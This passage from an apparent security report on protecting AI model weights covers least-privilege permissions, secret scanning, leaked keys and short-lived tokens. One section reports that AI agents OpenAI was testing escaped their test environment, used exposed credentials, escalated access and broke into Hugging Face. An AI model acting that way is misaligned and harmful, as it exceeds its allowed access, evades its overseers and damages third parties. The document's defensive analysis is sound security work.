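Based on the study's figures, the 184 applications with wildcards account for about 98% of all permissions granted. Ten of them use the full wildcard, which allows every action on every AWS service. The overall removable share of 99.65% therefore mostly reflects wildcards. The 61.78% figure is still large, and it is a better guide to what a careful team would find in its own policies.

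The study's way of counting can also exaggerate the reduction in permissions. One of its five case studies, a photo-management application, has 18 functions with 29 permissions each, or 522 grants. PrivLess finds that the application needs 22 different permissions, and the paper reports a 95.8% reduction, from 522 to 22. But the new policy gives all 22 to every function, so 396 grants remain, a reduction of 24%. The study's averages are less affected because the applications in its sample have fewer than two functions on average.

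The paper also reports that 18.8% of applications hold escalation permissions they don't need, but its results suggest a lower figure. They list 93 of 789 applications (11.8%) with such permissions and 19 that require them. If the 19 are among the 93, then 74 applications (9.4%) hold the permissions needlessly. Another 12 applications could switch off logs or alarms, and none needed to. A lab could start with permissions like these, since few programs need them and they would be very useful to an intruder.

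The case studies show how functions end up with permissions they don't need. In a restaurant-ordering application, 517 of the 570 grants came from one wildcard for a deployment service. The release process uses that service, but the functions never call it. A photo application allowed every function to use seven face-recognition actions that no code called.

The researchers tested the reduced policies on only five applications, one of which would not deploy. On AWS itself, they report that 21 of 31 functions behaved as before, but six of the 21 failed under both the original and reduced policies. Nine could not be tested there, and one that had worked under the original policy stopped working. A different function broke on a local imitation of AWS. The researchers attribute one of these two failures to a call through third-party code that PrivLess missed, and the other to randomness in the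 application.

The study's results may not apply fully to a lab because its sample covers only public projects, some of them starter templates, on one cloud and one framework. The study also excludes resource policies and malicious developers. A lab's internal code may be better or worse than the sample, but the tool doesn't depend on the two being similar. It takes about three minutes per application on average, so a lab could run it before every release.

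### Enforcing the smaller set while the program runs

*ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses code analysis to extract the permissions a function needs, writes a matching cloud policy, and then uses a language model trained for the purpose to insert a check into the function's code. Before each call to the cloud, the check looks up the service, resource and action on a list of allowed calls, and blocks the call if it is not there. The check still blocks unlisted calls if someone later widens the cloud policy.

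In a demonstration of *ALPS*, function A needed only its own database but could also start any other function. The researchers used A to start function B, which wrote a false record to a second database. With *ALPS* in place, A's attempt to start B failed. Its checks added an average of 3.9 milliseconds to a function's running time on AWS, 5.5 on Google Cloud and 7.2 on Azure.

Shin and colleagues report that the tool produced a policy naming specific resources for 94.8% of 8,322 functions, though their figures for each platform add up to 7,991 successes, or 96.0%. Neither percentage measures whether the policies were correct. Most of the failures involved resource names that the program chooses only while running, or calls that need a wildcard. Shin and colleagues scored the inserted code mainly by how closely its text resembled reference code, which is weak evidence that a security check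 works.

The checks also run inside the program they restrict, so an intruder who copies the function's short-lived token and uses it from another machine bypasses them. The cloud policy therefore has to be strict as well.

### Permissions that people hold

This code analysis doesn't help with a researcher who explores data by hand. People also tend to get access through groups, so when one member of a data team needs a data store, the whole team gets access to it.

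Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies*, call permissions that an identity holds but never uses "dormant". Blocking each person from every store they haven't used would remove these at once. The researchers rejected that because administrators could not keep a separate list for each person up to date as people change teams. They looked for a small number of new groups instead, such that

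new access = old access and (some new group contains the person and opens the store)

A solver chooses who belongs to each group and which data stores each group can access, to minimize dormant access. Everyone must keep access to the stores they have used, and nobody may have access to a kind of data, such as card numbers, that they have never worked with. Each person left with a lot of dormant access adds a penalty. The solver also favors grouping people with similar records of activity, to keep the groups understandable.

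The researchers tested this on data from eight companies with between 13 and 150 users each. Twenty new groups were enough to remove nearly all dormant access at seven of the companies, and the largest needed about 50. The result is less impressive for the smallest company, because 20 groups are enough to give each of its 13 users their own.

They also simulated an attacker who takes over one to three accounts at random. Removing unused access cut the number of stores this attacker could reach by 86% to 88% at the largest company, but by only 8% to 22% at the smallest, because a few users there had legitimate access to much of the data. For an attacker who knows the policies and picks the best accounts, the researchers first excluded the 30% of users with the widest access. Such an attacker would choose those accounts, and removing unused access does little to protect them. It also does little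 to protect the accounts of the few engineers at a lab who need all the weights, so the lab has to protect those by other means.

### How removal breaks things

A permission that nobody has used for months may still be necessary. If a job runs at regular intervals and the auditor looks at a random stretch of log, the chance of seeing it is

chance = length of log ÷ time between runs (at most 1)

| Length of record | Quarterly job | Yearly job |
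|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 8% |
| 90 days | 99% | 25% |
| 400 days | 100% | 100% |

Even a 90-day log can miss a quarterly job. If the job runs on July 1 and October 1, a log of the 90 days to September 30 starts on July 3 and misses both runs. AWS advises customers to choose the shortest period possible so that its policy generator finishes sooner, which is poor advice for a role with quarterly work.

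Some code runs only when something else goes wrong. For example, a training job might write to a backup store only if the main store is full. The log may never show that write, but code analysis can find the call unless it goes through a helper library.

Emergency permissions are harder to review, because usage data from a year without an emergency doesn't show which ones are needed. An engineer may have to restore a deleted model with a permission that nobody has used since the lab set it up. The lab has to decide which emergencies to prepare for and put the permissions they require in a separate role from the one engineers use every day. It can then rehearse with that role and set an alarm for any other use of it.

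Removing a permission that is still needed also makes later removals harder, because an engineer whose overnight job fails as a result is likely to ask for a wildcard permission next time.

### Removing permissions safely

The build job from the previous section, which can read the weights store because somebody once had to package a model for release, is a good test case. Say it last read the weights five months ago. The lab could proceed as follows:

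1. *Choose an observation window longer than the slowest known cycle.* If releases happen twice a year, 90 days is too short. The lab also searches the build scripts for code that reads the weights.
2. *Find the owner.* Somebody on the release team has to confirm whether the next release will use this job.
3. *Deny on trial.* The lab adds a statement that denies the build job access to the weights store and leaves the old grant in place, where the denial overrides it.
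4. *Exercise the job.* The lab runs a practice release and looks in the log for refusals.
5. *Restore or finish.* If something breaks, deleting the one statement brings the access back, usually within minutes. If nothing breaks, the lab deletes the old grant.

Two of the studies restrict access without editing the existing policy. Kazdagli and colleagues combine their new policies with the existing ones, so that a request must pass both, because they feared introducing errors into rules that were already complex. One version of D'Antoni and colleagues' tool takes a list of unused permissions and writes a denial that covers them. Its first attempt denied everything, because the unused permissions came from different services and their names had no common prefix, so the narrowest single pattern that covered them all was the full wildcard. Once the tool could list several patterns, it removed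 an average of 57% of the actions from six roles. A person should review a generated denial before it takes effect.

Filieri and colleagues' live test is a good model for the practice run. They replaced one component's policy at a time, left the others alone, ran scenarios that they had traced through the application, searched the logs for refusals and then restored the old policy. Only one component failed, and the failure showed up immediately, in 12 of its 16 scenarios. PrivLess also tested calls that the new policy should refuse, and the cloud refused every one.

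A trial denial only tests the jobs that run while it is in place. If the lab cannot rehearse a yearly job, it has to keep the denial in place for a year to be sure the permission is not needed. The old grant stays in the policy all that time, which is acceptable as long as nobody removes the denial by mistake.

Naming an owner is the step that organisations most easily skip. Yeboah-Duako and Datta emailed the owners of their five case-study applications on June 2, 2026, with the findings and suggested fixes, and had received no reply when they wrote the paper. Volunteers who maintain free software have no duty to reply, but a lab's service accounts often outlast the projects and people that created them, leaving nobody to ask. The lab can set a rule, for example, that a program identity without an owner gets a trial denial after two weeks' notice, starting with identities that can reach weights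 or change policies.

### Why the excess grows back

A clean-up removes only the permissions that are unneeded at the time, and more can build up afterwards. Kazdagli and colleagues note that policies may start out well designed and then deteriorate as people move between teams and engineers build new services. Excess permissions also build up when someone widens a role to fix an urgent problem and forgets to narrow it again. Nearly all the new program identities in Parisel's Azure data received an existing set of permissions, so any excess in a popular set spreads to new identities.

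A policy with wildcards can grant more permissions over time without anyone editing it, because a rule that allows every action on a service also covers actions the provider adds later. AWS has more than 20,000 distinct actions, according to Filieri and colleagues, and it added 1,760 new operations in 2025. Replacing each wildcard with a list of actions prevents this growth, but someone must then edit the policy whenever the program needs an action that is not on the list.

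Ready-made policies also gain permissions over time, because the provider edits them. AWS warns that these policies may grant more than a customer needs. Customers cannot change them, and an update by AWS reaches every identity that uses them. In the best-known case, AWS mistakenly gave its support role permission to read stored files at 23:48 UTC on December 21, 2021, and had reversed the change by 08:23 the next morning (AWS, 2021). AWS says nobody could have used the permission, because only a few tightly controlled support systems can take on the role and those systems cannot fetch customers' files. Customers cannot check for themselves that the systems lack this ability.

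The permission was in place for about eight and a half hours. A lab that scans its policies once a day, at a time unrelated to the change, would have had roughly a 36% chance of catching it. A lab that compares each new version of a ready-made policy with the last would have caught it at its next check, even if the permission had already been removed, because AWS publishes the changes. Encrypting the weights with the lab's own key would also have helped.

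AWS is still expanding the same policy, and on April 21, 2026, it added 105 permissions to help its staff troubleshoot more services. Most such additions are probably harmless, and reading all 105 would be tedious. Software can filter them first and send reviewers only those that allow reading stored data, using encryption keys or changing policies.

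## Finding leaked and forgotten credentials

Cutting excess permissions limits the damage a stolen key can do, but the key still works for anyone who gets a copy, and people often make copies by accident. For example, a researcher might paste an access key into a notebook to read a folder of weights, save the notebook with the project's code, then notice the key a week later and delete it. By then there may be copies in the project's history, on a colleague's laptop and in the log of a job that ran the notebook. Secret scanning, the automated search of code, logs and files for credentials left in readable form, is meant to find those copies before a thief does.

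### Where copies of a key collect

Code repositories store every saved version of a project (a "commit"). Deleting a key from a notebook creates a new version, but the key remains in the older ones, so a scan has to read the whole history. GitHub's scanner does this for every branch, or separate line of work, in a repository.

Some copies survive outside that history. Anyone can "fork" a public GitHub repository, making a linked copy to work on. In a 2024 post for Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog, Leon showed that commits made in a fork stay reachable through the original repository after the fork's owner deletes it (*Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*). A visitor needs only the commit's identifier, and GitHub accepts shortened identifiers, sometimes of just four characters, which leaves only 65,536 to try. Leon checked three much-forked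 repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 valid keys in deleted forks. The users had apparently typed a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork. Private work can also leak this way. If a lab publishes a project but keeps a private fork with extra features, outsiders can read whatever the lab committed to that fork before publication.

Notebooks are worth searching separately because they save both code and its output, so a key can remain in the output after somebody deletes it from the code. The security company Wiz scanned public repositories for a month and described notebooks as a rich source of secrets. In Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, four of the five most common kinds of secret were keys for AI services.

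A lab's private repositories probably need scanning more than its public ones. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began entirely outside repositories, in chat, task-tracking and document-sharing tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. Those leaks were more often critical than leaks in repositories, perhaps because people paste keys into a chat when something important breaks and a colleague needs access immediately.

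Build machines, which assemble and test software automatically, collect credentials because they need them to fetch code and publish results. GitGuardian examined data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages and copied secrets from the machines it reached. Of the 6,943 machines in the data, 59% were build machines. The 6,943 machines held 33,185 different secrets, each of which appeared about nine times on average.

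GitGuardian also counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, though this comparison doesn't account for differences in what people use the assistant to build. GitGuardian sells leak detection, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a vendor's count is not a census, because it depends on what the detectors recognise and how the vendor treats duplicates. Finding a key also doesn't show that it was live or that anybody misused it.

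### Recognising a credential in text

A scanner mainly uses two tests. The first is to match patterns, because many issuers give their keys a recognisable format that a rule can describe. Keys for SendGrid, an email service, consist of "SG." followed by two runs of characters, 22 and 43 long.

The second test measures randomness, for credentials with no fixed shape. A common measure is Shannon entropy:

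H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string made up of the character c, and the sum runs over every distinct character. The word "password" scores 2.75, while a string of 32 different characters scores 5. A scanner reports strings that score above some threshold. It can falsely report a file's fingerprint, which programs use to check that the file hasn't changed, because the fingerprint looks as random as a key. It can also miss short passwords, since even a well-chosen eight-character password can't score more than 3.

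Patterns fail in less obvious ways. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested TruffleHog, another popular scanner called Gitleaks, and a scanner that Mishra wrote. Mishra generated credentials from the scanners' own rules and placed them where real keys appear, such as in quoted text, function calls and web addresses.

Mishra's scanner found at least 99.8% of the credentials in ten of the settings but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Five of its rules required the key to end at the edge of a word, and a hyphen doesn't count as part of a word, so they could miss keys ending in one. If SendGrid picks the last character at random from its 64 possibilities, the SendGrid rule misses about one key in 64. In Gitleaks 8.21.2, the patterns for six of the nine credential types it could detect, including AWS access keys, accepted only certain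 characters after the key. They matched a key in quotation marks but missed the same key before a comma, a closing bracket or the "&" that separates the parts of a web address.

Both scanners had passed their own projects' tests because those tests always put the key in the same kind of place. Mishra's first fix made two rules fail on a case they had previously handled, and only a further test revealed the problem. A lab that writes patterns for its own keys could use the same method. It could also run two scanners, since no setting in the study defeated all three.

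Mishra's study can't show which scanner is best. It used 400 credentials but only ten types, and each scanner found either all or none of the credentials of a given type, so there were effectively ten observations. At the widest gap, one scanner found four types that another missed, and missed none that the other found. If the two were equally good, a split that lopsided would still occur one time in eight.

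False alarms take up more of an auditor's time. On 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects, Mishra's scanner reported 0.034 findings per thousand lines, Gitleaks 0.208 and TruffleHog 0.233, and none was a real leak. At those rates, a lab with 50 million lines of code would have between 1,700 and about 11,700 false alarms to clear, depending on the scanner, though Mishra does not claim that the rates would hold elsewhere. Much of the difference between scanners came from fake keys in the project that contains Mishra's own scanner, which is set up to skip them.

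### Keys that the source code never contained

Even a perfect scan of source code can miss a key that is added to the program later. For example, a web application's code might contain only the name of a setting, such as "storage key". The build machine looks up the value and writes it into the finished file, which the website then sends to every visitor's browser.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched records of 10 million rendered websites and confirmed 1,748 live credentials for 14 services. JavaScript files contained 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were only in files that build tools generate. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months. One belonged to a bank that regulators class as systemically important, and gave full control of several of the bank's AWS services, including the one that manages its encryption keys.

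Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on 194 real credentials that one organisation's web applications were sending to browsers. The best scanner that reads files as plain text found 36.6% of them, and the best one that examines the application as it runs found 77.8%. All nine together found 86.1%, and only a human analyst spotted the remaining 27. Some of the credentials that scanners did find were encrypted, with the decryption key in the same file, so a text search would miss them but a browser or a thief could decrypt them.

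These figures come from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud, and Gorijala developed one of the tools tested. A language model and an analyst compiled the list of 194, so it leaves out anything they both overlooked, and the true miss rate may be higher. A lab should therefore scan what it publishes as well as what it writes, including web pages, packages and the logs from building them.

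### Checking whether a find still works

When a scanner finds a possible key, it can check with the issuer whether the key is valid. For AWS keys, TruffleHog sends a request that returns only the identity behind the key, so the check doesn't read or change any data. GitHub's *About validity checks* describes the same approach, in which GitHub uses the least intrusive request each service offers and repeats the check periodically.

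Demir and colleagues' data show how much this filter removes:

| Service | Candidates | Live | Share live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | under 0.01% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | under 0.1% |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Stripe (payments) | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram (messaging) | 219 | 186 | 85% |

Only 0.09% of all the candidates were live, mainly because the GitHub rule matched any 40-character string of a certain kind, and web pages use such strings for many other purposes. Without GitHub and Cloudflare, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates (21%) were live. Many of the others were probably real keys that their owners had already revoked.

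A lab should not assume a credential is harmless because a scanner could not confirm that it works. GitGuardian (2026) found that issuers offer no way to check whether about 46% of critical secrets work. A typical example is a password for an internal database, which can only be tested on the database itself, where an outside scanner can't reach it. The lab's own scanner can test the password if the lab gives it access to the database.

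### Tracing the owner

Dealing with a live key may involve several teams. In the notebook example, the researcher who saved the key can delete the line, but the key may belong to a service account that another team runs, and revoking it may stop a third team's nightly jobs. The scanner can identify the researcher from the commit. The request that confirms an AWS key is live also returns the account and identity it belongs to, which helps find the team that runs the service account. The audit log shows which programs use the key, and therefore which teams revoking it would affect.

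GitHub's *Organizing remediation efforts for leaked secrets* recommends assigning each alert to the person who committed the secret or to the repository's administrator. This is a sensible start, but perhaps neither has permission to revoke the secret.

Auditors can find forgotten credentials by checking the cloud's own list of issued keys. This list includes keys that may appear in no file the lab can scan, such as a valid key on a former contractor's laptop. Auditors can look for keys that are old, have not been used for months or have no owner, and switch them off on trial, as with unneeded permissions. The share of very old AWS keys in Datadog's data suggests that many organisations never do this. GitGuardian retested a set of leaked credentials that were valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. At that rate, it would take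 nearly eight more years for half of the remaining ones to stop working.

### Blocking a key at the moment of upload

It is easier to stop a key before it enters the Git history than to deal with it afterwards. GitHub's push protection, for example, scans each upload and blocks it if it contains a recognised credential. The developer then removes the key and tries again.

GitHub's push protection has several gaps. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, it is on by default for individual users who upload to public repositories, but an administrator has to switch it on for a private one. Anyone who can write to a protected repository can override a block by giving a reason. If the reason is "I'll fix it later", GitHub opens an alert. If the user says the key is a false positive or is used in tests, GitHub records the alert as already closed. An auditor who reads only open alerts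 would therefore miss a real key that a developer had labeled a test key. A lab can require a second person to approve each override, and probably should for repositories whose code handles model weights.

GitHub may not block older formats of some tokens, because their patterns produce too many false positives. It also doesn't block a secret that already has an alert in the same repository, so a developer can upload it again. Blocking therefore reduces the work of scanning but doesn't replace it.

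The issuer of a leaked credential can revoke it even if the owner does nothing. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* describes a service that searches public repositories, public code packages, comments and wikis, and reports any credential it finds to the company that issued it, which then decides whether to revoke it. When a service needs a pair of credentials, GitHub raises an alert only if both are in the same file. This reduces false positives but misses pairs split across two files.

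### What outsiders found at AI companies

In November 2025, Wiz published a scan of the private companies in the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent AI firms. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a search that went beyond the companies' main repositories in three ways:

- *Depth*: the full history of each repository, forks and deleted forks, build logs and gists (short files that people share on GitHub).
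- *Perimeter*: the personal repositories of employees and contributors. Wiz started with each company's public list of members and added followers, people who had contributed code, accounts with the company's name in their profile, and matching accounts on other sites.
- *Coverage*: types of key that other scanners often miss, many of them for AI services.

Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the companies. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, which suggests the leak came from a personal account. The largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. At a company that Wiz didn't name, a token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Employees at the same company had leaked keys that exposed the training data of many private models.

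Wiz sells this kind of scanning and started from the stated assumption that any AI company with a large enough GitHub presence has exposed secrets. It excluded the few companies with no GitHub presence, so the 65% is a share of the rest. It counted a company as leaking if it exposed even one valid key, whether that key gave access to a thousand models or a test account. The figure is good evidence that leaks are common at these companies, but not of how much a thief could have taken from a typical one.

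Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the affected company or got no reply. Demir and colleagues had similar trouble in an academic study. Of the 9,746 emails they sent about keys they had found, 58% bounced, though at least one message got through to about two-thirds of the sites. A lab can fix this almost for free by publishing a security contact address that somebody reads.

A warning can also reach the wrong person. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left a key in a GitHub repository. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which appeared to have learned from SpaceX and Tesla data. GitGuardian's system alerted the employee on March 2, 2025, but the key still worked on April 30. GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team that day, and the repository was removed within hours.

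A leaked key stays useful to a thief for

time until someone notices + time until someone who can act hears of it + time to revoke

At xAI, a leaked key still worked 59 days after an automated alert went to the employee who had exposed it. The key let its holder query the models, which is less serious than stealing the weights, though thieves also resell that kind of access. Automated alerts should go to the security team as well as the person who made the mistake, who may ignore the email or be too embarrassed to pass it on.

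### Poisoned suppliers and keys that change meaning

A lab whose own code contains no secrets can still lose them through a supplier. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports how this happened in March 2026 to users of LiteLLM, a free program that passes requests to different AI models:

1. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a poisoned version of Trivy, a program that checks software for weaknesses.
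2. LiteLLM's build process installed Trivy automatically. The poisoned version could read the build machine's credentials, and the group took the tokens that LiteLLM uses to publish its releases.
3. On March 24, the group used those tokens to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which copied credentials from the machines that installed them.

The malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes. The security firm Hudson Rock later obtained an archive of 433,909 stolen files and linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Some files contained cloud keys and database passwords but nothing to show whose they were, so their owners may not know about the theft. Another firm, CloudSEK, said its similar count measures exposure, not confirmed break-ins.

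A scan of those companies' repositories for secrets could have found nothing, because the build machines received the credentials only when they ran. A lab can protect itself by knowing in advance which credentials each machine can read. If a supplier is compromised, the lab can then replace all of them without waiting to find out which were stolen. Trivy was itself a security tool, and a secret scanner also needs to read everything it checks, so secret scanners belong on the list of programs to distrust.

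A key that was safe to publish can also become dangerous later. Google's API keys (an API lets programs send requests to a service) began mainly as a way to bill the right customer, and Google told developers to put them in public web pages, for example to display a map. In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that this was no longer safe. When someone turned on the service for Google's Gemini models in a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys, including those already on public pages, could use it too. Nobody received a warning. An outsider could copy a key from a public page and use it to read files that the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges.

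Leon found 2,863 live keys with this access in an archive of web pages from November 2025. One had been on a Google product's page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then accepted it as a bug. It began blocking leaked keys from Gemini and said that new keys from its AI Studio would work only with Gemini by default. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* (2026) cites one user's claim of a bill for $82,314 in two days, against a usual $180 a month, but says nobody knows whether thieves exploited the problem widely.

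A scanner that correctly marked these keys as harmless in 2023 would have been wrong later, even though neither the keys nor the pages had changed. So an audit should record why it dismissed a key and recheck that key whenever its project gains a new service. Leon recommends checking the oldest keys first, since developers are most likely to have published those under the old advice.

### Exposed user tokens in the Hugging Face breach

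In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, partly by using credentials that people had left in public. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on July 10, confirmed that the accounts could upload files, and shared the credentials with other agents. Between July 10 and July 13, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems and collected more powerful credentials, including some for its production systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

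The exposed credentials belonged to users, so a search of Hugging Face's own code would not have found them. But Hugging Face hosted the dataset and had issued the credentials, so it could have found and canceled them. Users probably thought each token gave access only to their own account. A company that hosts other people's files should therefore search for escalation paths from an ordinary customer's account as well as from those of its own staff and programs.

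Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The company had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had reached, had begun replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their tokens. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the breach. On July 20, ten days after the agent's discovery in the dataset, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to rotate them. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them, which helped both companies realise they were investigating the same attack.

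### The order of repair

Deleting an exposed key from a file should be the last step, because deletion doesn't affect copies that other people already have.

The lab should first revoke the key, so every copy stops working at once. Demir and colleagues measured how often site owners skip this. In the two weeks after the warnings, the number of exposed credentials fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After about six months, 660 still worked. Some owners seem to have thought that taking the key off the page solved the problem.

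The lab then has to replace the key, which is why people put off revoking it. If a training run depends on the leaked key, revoking it stops the run. If the key doesn't give access to anything important, the lab can create a new one, move the programs over and then revoke the old one, as long as someone sets a deadline in hours. That delay isn't justified for a publicly exposed key that can read model weights, because an interrupted run does less harm than a stolen model. Keys that expire automatically shorten the exposure, but a thief can still use one until it expires.

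After a leaked key is rotated, someone has to try the old key and confirm that it fails. After the LiteLLM theft, one large American technology company told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had rotated all its stolen credentials. The company's disclosure policy allowed testing, so Beaumont tried the stolen credentials, and almost all of them still worked.

After revoking the key, the lab checks the audit log for anything that used it. The search should start from when the key was first exposed, not from the day of the alert. For the researcher's notebook, that is the commit that added the key. Unfamiliar network addresses, or requests for files that the usual program never reads, suggest a thief. A thief may also have used the key to create another, which would still work after the first was revoked. All this depends on logging that was already on before the leak, so GitHub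 advises customers to turn on log streaming and include network addresses in their logs before any incident.

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* says that revoking or rotating a leaked secret may be enough, so removing it from the code afterward is optional. It also says that rewriting a repository's history has serious side effects. The rewrite can destroy other people's work, and anyone who compares an old copy with the new history can see exactly where the secret was. A colleague with an old copy can also put the secret back with an ordinary push. Forks keep their copies of the secret unless their owners cooperate.

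Some copies of a leaked key can't be deleted. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes getting three language models to reproduce keys for AI services that they had apparently memorised in training. Each key had a match in public code on GitHub, though the researchers didn't test whether any still worked. Deleting a key from a repository doesn't remove it from a model that someone else has already trained, but the key stops working once the issuer revokes it.

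## Replacing long-lived keys with short-lived tokens and guarded keys

Revoking a leaked key depends on somebody noticing the leak. A lab can rely less on this by giving its programs tokens that expire within hours, with a new one for each job, so that no file has to hold a lasting secret. Where it can't avoid a lasting key, such as the one that encrypts its weights, it can keep that key inside a key management service. With either change, auditors spend less time hunting for copies of keys and more time checking the rules about who may obtain a token or use a key. A mistake in such a rule helped an attacker get into the hosting company Railway in October 2026.

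### How a program gets a token without a stored secret

Take a job that runs on an outside build platform and uploads finished software to the lab's cloud. Traditionally an engineer creates an access key and saves it in the platform's settings, where it may stay for years. Under a newer arrangement, workload identity federation, the platform vouches for the job instead. It needs no secret from the lab to do this, because it started the job itself and has a record of which repository and branch the code came from. The exchange runs as follows:

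1. The job asks the platform for a signed statement about itself, usually in the format of OpenID Connect (OIDC), a common standard for proving identity between organisations. The statement contains an issuer (the platform), an audience (the service that should receive it), a subject (the job, described by repository and branch) and an expiry time a few minutes away.
2. The platform signs the statement with its private key.
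3. The job sends the statement to the cloud's token service, along with the name of the role it wants.
4. The token service fetches the platform's public keys, verifies the signature, and compares the issuer, audience and subject with the role's trust policy.
5. If everything matches, the service returns a token for that role, typically valid for an hour.

In one line:

token issued = (valid signature) and (not expired) and (trusted issuer) and (right audience) and (subject fits the rule)

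After its own security incident, Cypress, which makes software for testing websites, advised customers to stop storing long-lived tokens in a repository's settings. It recommended that they instead use the token their build platform issues for each job, which expires when the job ends.

Programs on the cloud's own machines can get tokens from the metadata service, a local address. It returns a token for the machine's role to any program on the machine that requests one, including malware. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the code that TeamPCP planted in the scanner Trivy used the metadata service to collect AWS, Google and Azure credentials from infected machines. A lab should therefore keep unvetted software off any machine whose role can reach the weights.

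An auditor can check each part of the exchange separately.

| Part | What the auditor checks | What a mistake allows |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and issuer | Whether the service accepts only keys that belong to the named issuer | One identity system can vouch for another's users |
| Audience | Whether each service refuses tokens made for a different service | Whoever receives a token can reuse it elsewhere |
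| Subject | Which programs fit the rule | The wrong program takes on the role |
| Role | Its effective permissions | A correct exchange gives away too much |
| Lifetime | How long the token lasts and who can extend it | A "short-lived" token lasts all day |

### How a loose subject rule lets the wrong program in

Public build platforms often sign every customer's statements as the same issuer, so a job in a stranger's account also passes the issuer check. The audience check may not help either, since a job on GitHub's build service can choose the audience. The lab then has only the subject rule to distinguish its jobs from everyone else's.

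Suppose a lab called Northlab wants only the main branch of its "release" repository to take on a role. The asterisk stands for any run of characters, and the subjects are simplified.

| Subject rule | Jobs that can take on the role |
|---|---|
| None | Any job on the platform, whoever owns it |
| northlab* | All of Northlab's jobs, and those of anyone who registers an account named "northlab-tools" |
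| northlab/* | Any job in any Northlab repository, including abandoned experiments |
| northlab/release/* | Any branch of the release repository, whether or not anyone has reviewed it |
| northlab/release/main | Jobs from the main branch only |

Leaving the slash out of "northlab/*" opens the role to outsiders. The mistake causes no failures that would expose it, because Northlab's own jobs still get their tokens.

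To find such mistakes, the auditor lists every role whose trust policy accepts an outside issuer and records which program each role is for. A solver can then check each policy against that record, as it did for access to a weights store. It is also worth starting a job from an unapproved branch to confirm that the cloud refuses it and logs the refusal.

Even "northlab/release/main" gives access to more people than it seems to, because anyone who can get a change onto the main branch can decide what code runs with the role's permissions. The graph of who can reach what needs an arrow to the role from each of those people and from any program that can merge changes by itself.

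### How much time expiry takes from a thief

Suppose a lab replaces a key every *T* days and a copy leaks at a moment that has nothing to do with the schedule. On average the leak happens halfway through the key's life, so the thief has *T* ÷ 2 left:

- A key replaced every 90 days gives the thief 45 days.
- A token that expires after one hour gives the thief 30 minutes.

A 90-day key lasts 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token. Where the damage grows with time, that ratio largely determines how much more damage a thief can do with the key. iTnews, an Australian technology news site, reported that Google's threat researchers and its security subsidiary Mandiant had found fraudulent AI charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims. At $100,000 a day, a thief who stole a credential halfway through its life would run up about $2,100 on a one-hour token, and $4.5 million on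 a 90-day key if nobody noticed.

Other attacks need a fixed amount of time and do all their damage once they finish. If the thief needs time *x*, the chance of finishing before the credential expires is

chance = 1 − *x* ÷ *T* (or zero, if *x* is longer than *T*)

| What the thief wants | Time needed | One-hour token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file describing a training method | 1 minute | 98% | Over 99.9% |
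| A search through a large code repository | 30 minutes | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 terabytes of weights at 1 gigabyte a second | 2.8 hours | 0% | 99.9% |

The calculations assume that the thief starts at once, but expiry helps the lab most when the thief is delayed. A one-hour token found in a build log the next day is useless, and the keys that Leon found in deleted forks would have been useless too if they had expired.

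Thieves are getting faster, though. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* describes a campaign in November 2026 whose operators used AI to find targets, test the stolen credentials and rank them by resale value. They took more than 50,000 credentials in ten days, or about three and a half a minute. An automated thief who tests a token within seconds of stealing it can use it for nearly all of the token's remaining lifetime.

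Expiry also does little against a thief who is still inside the machine where the program runs, because that thief can request a new token whenever the old one runs out. In that case

exposure = time until the lab removes the thief + what remains of the last token

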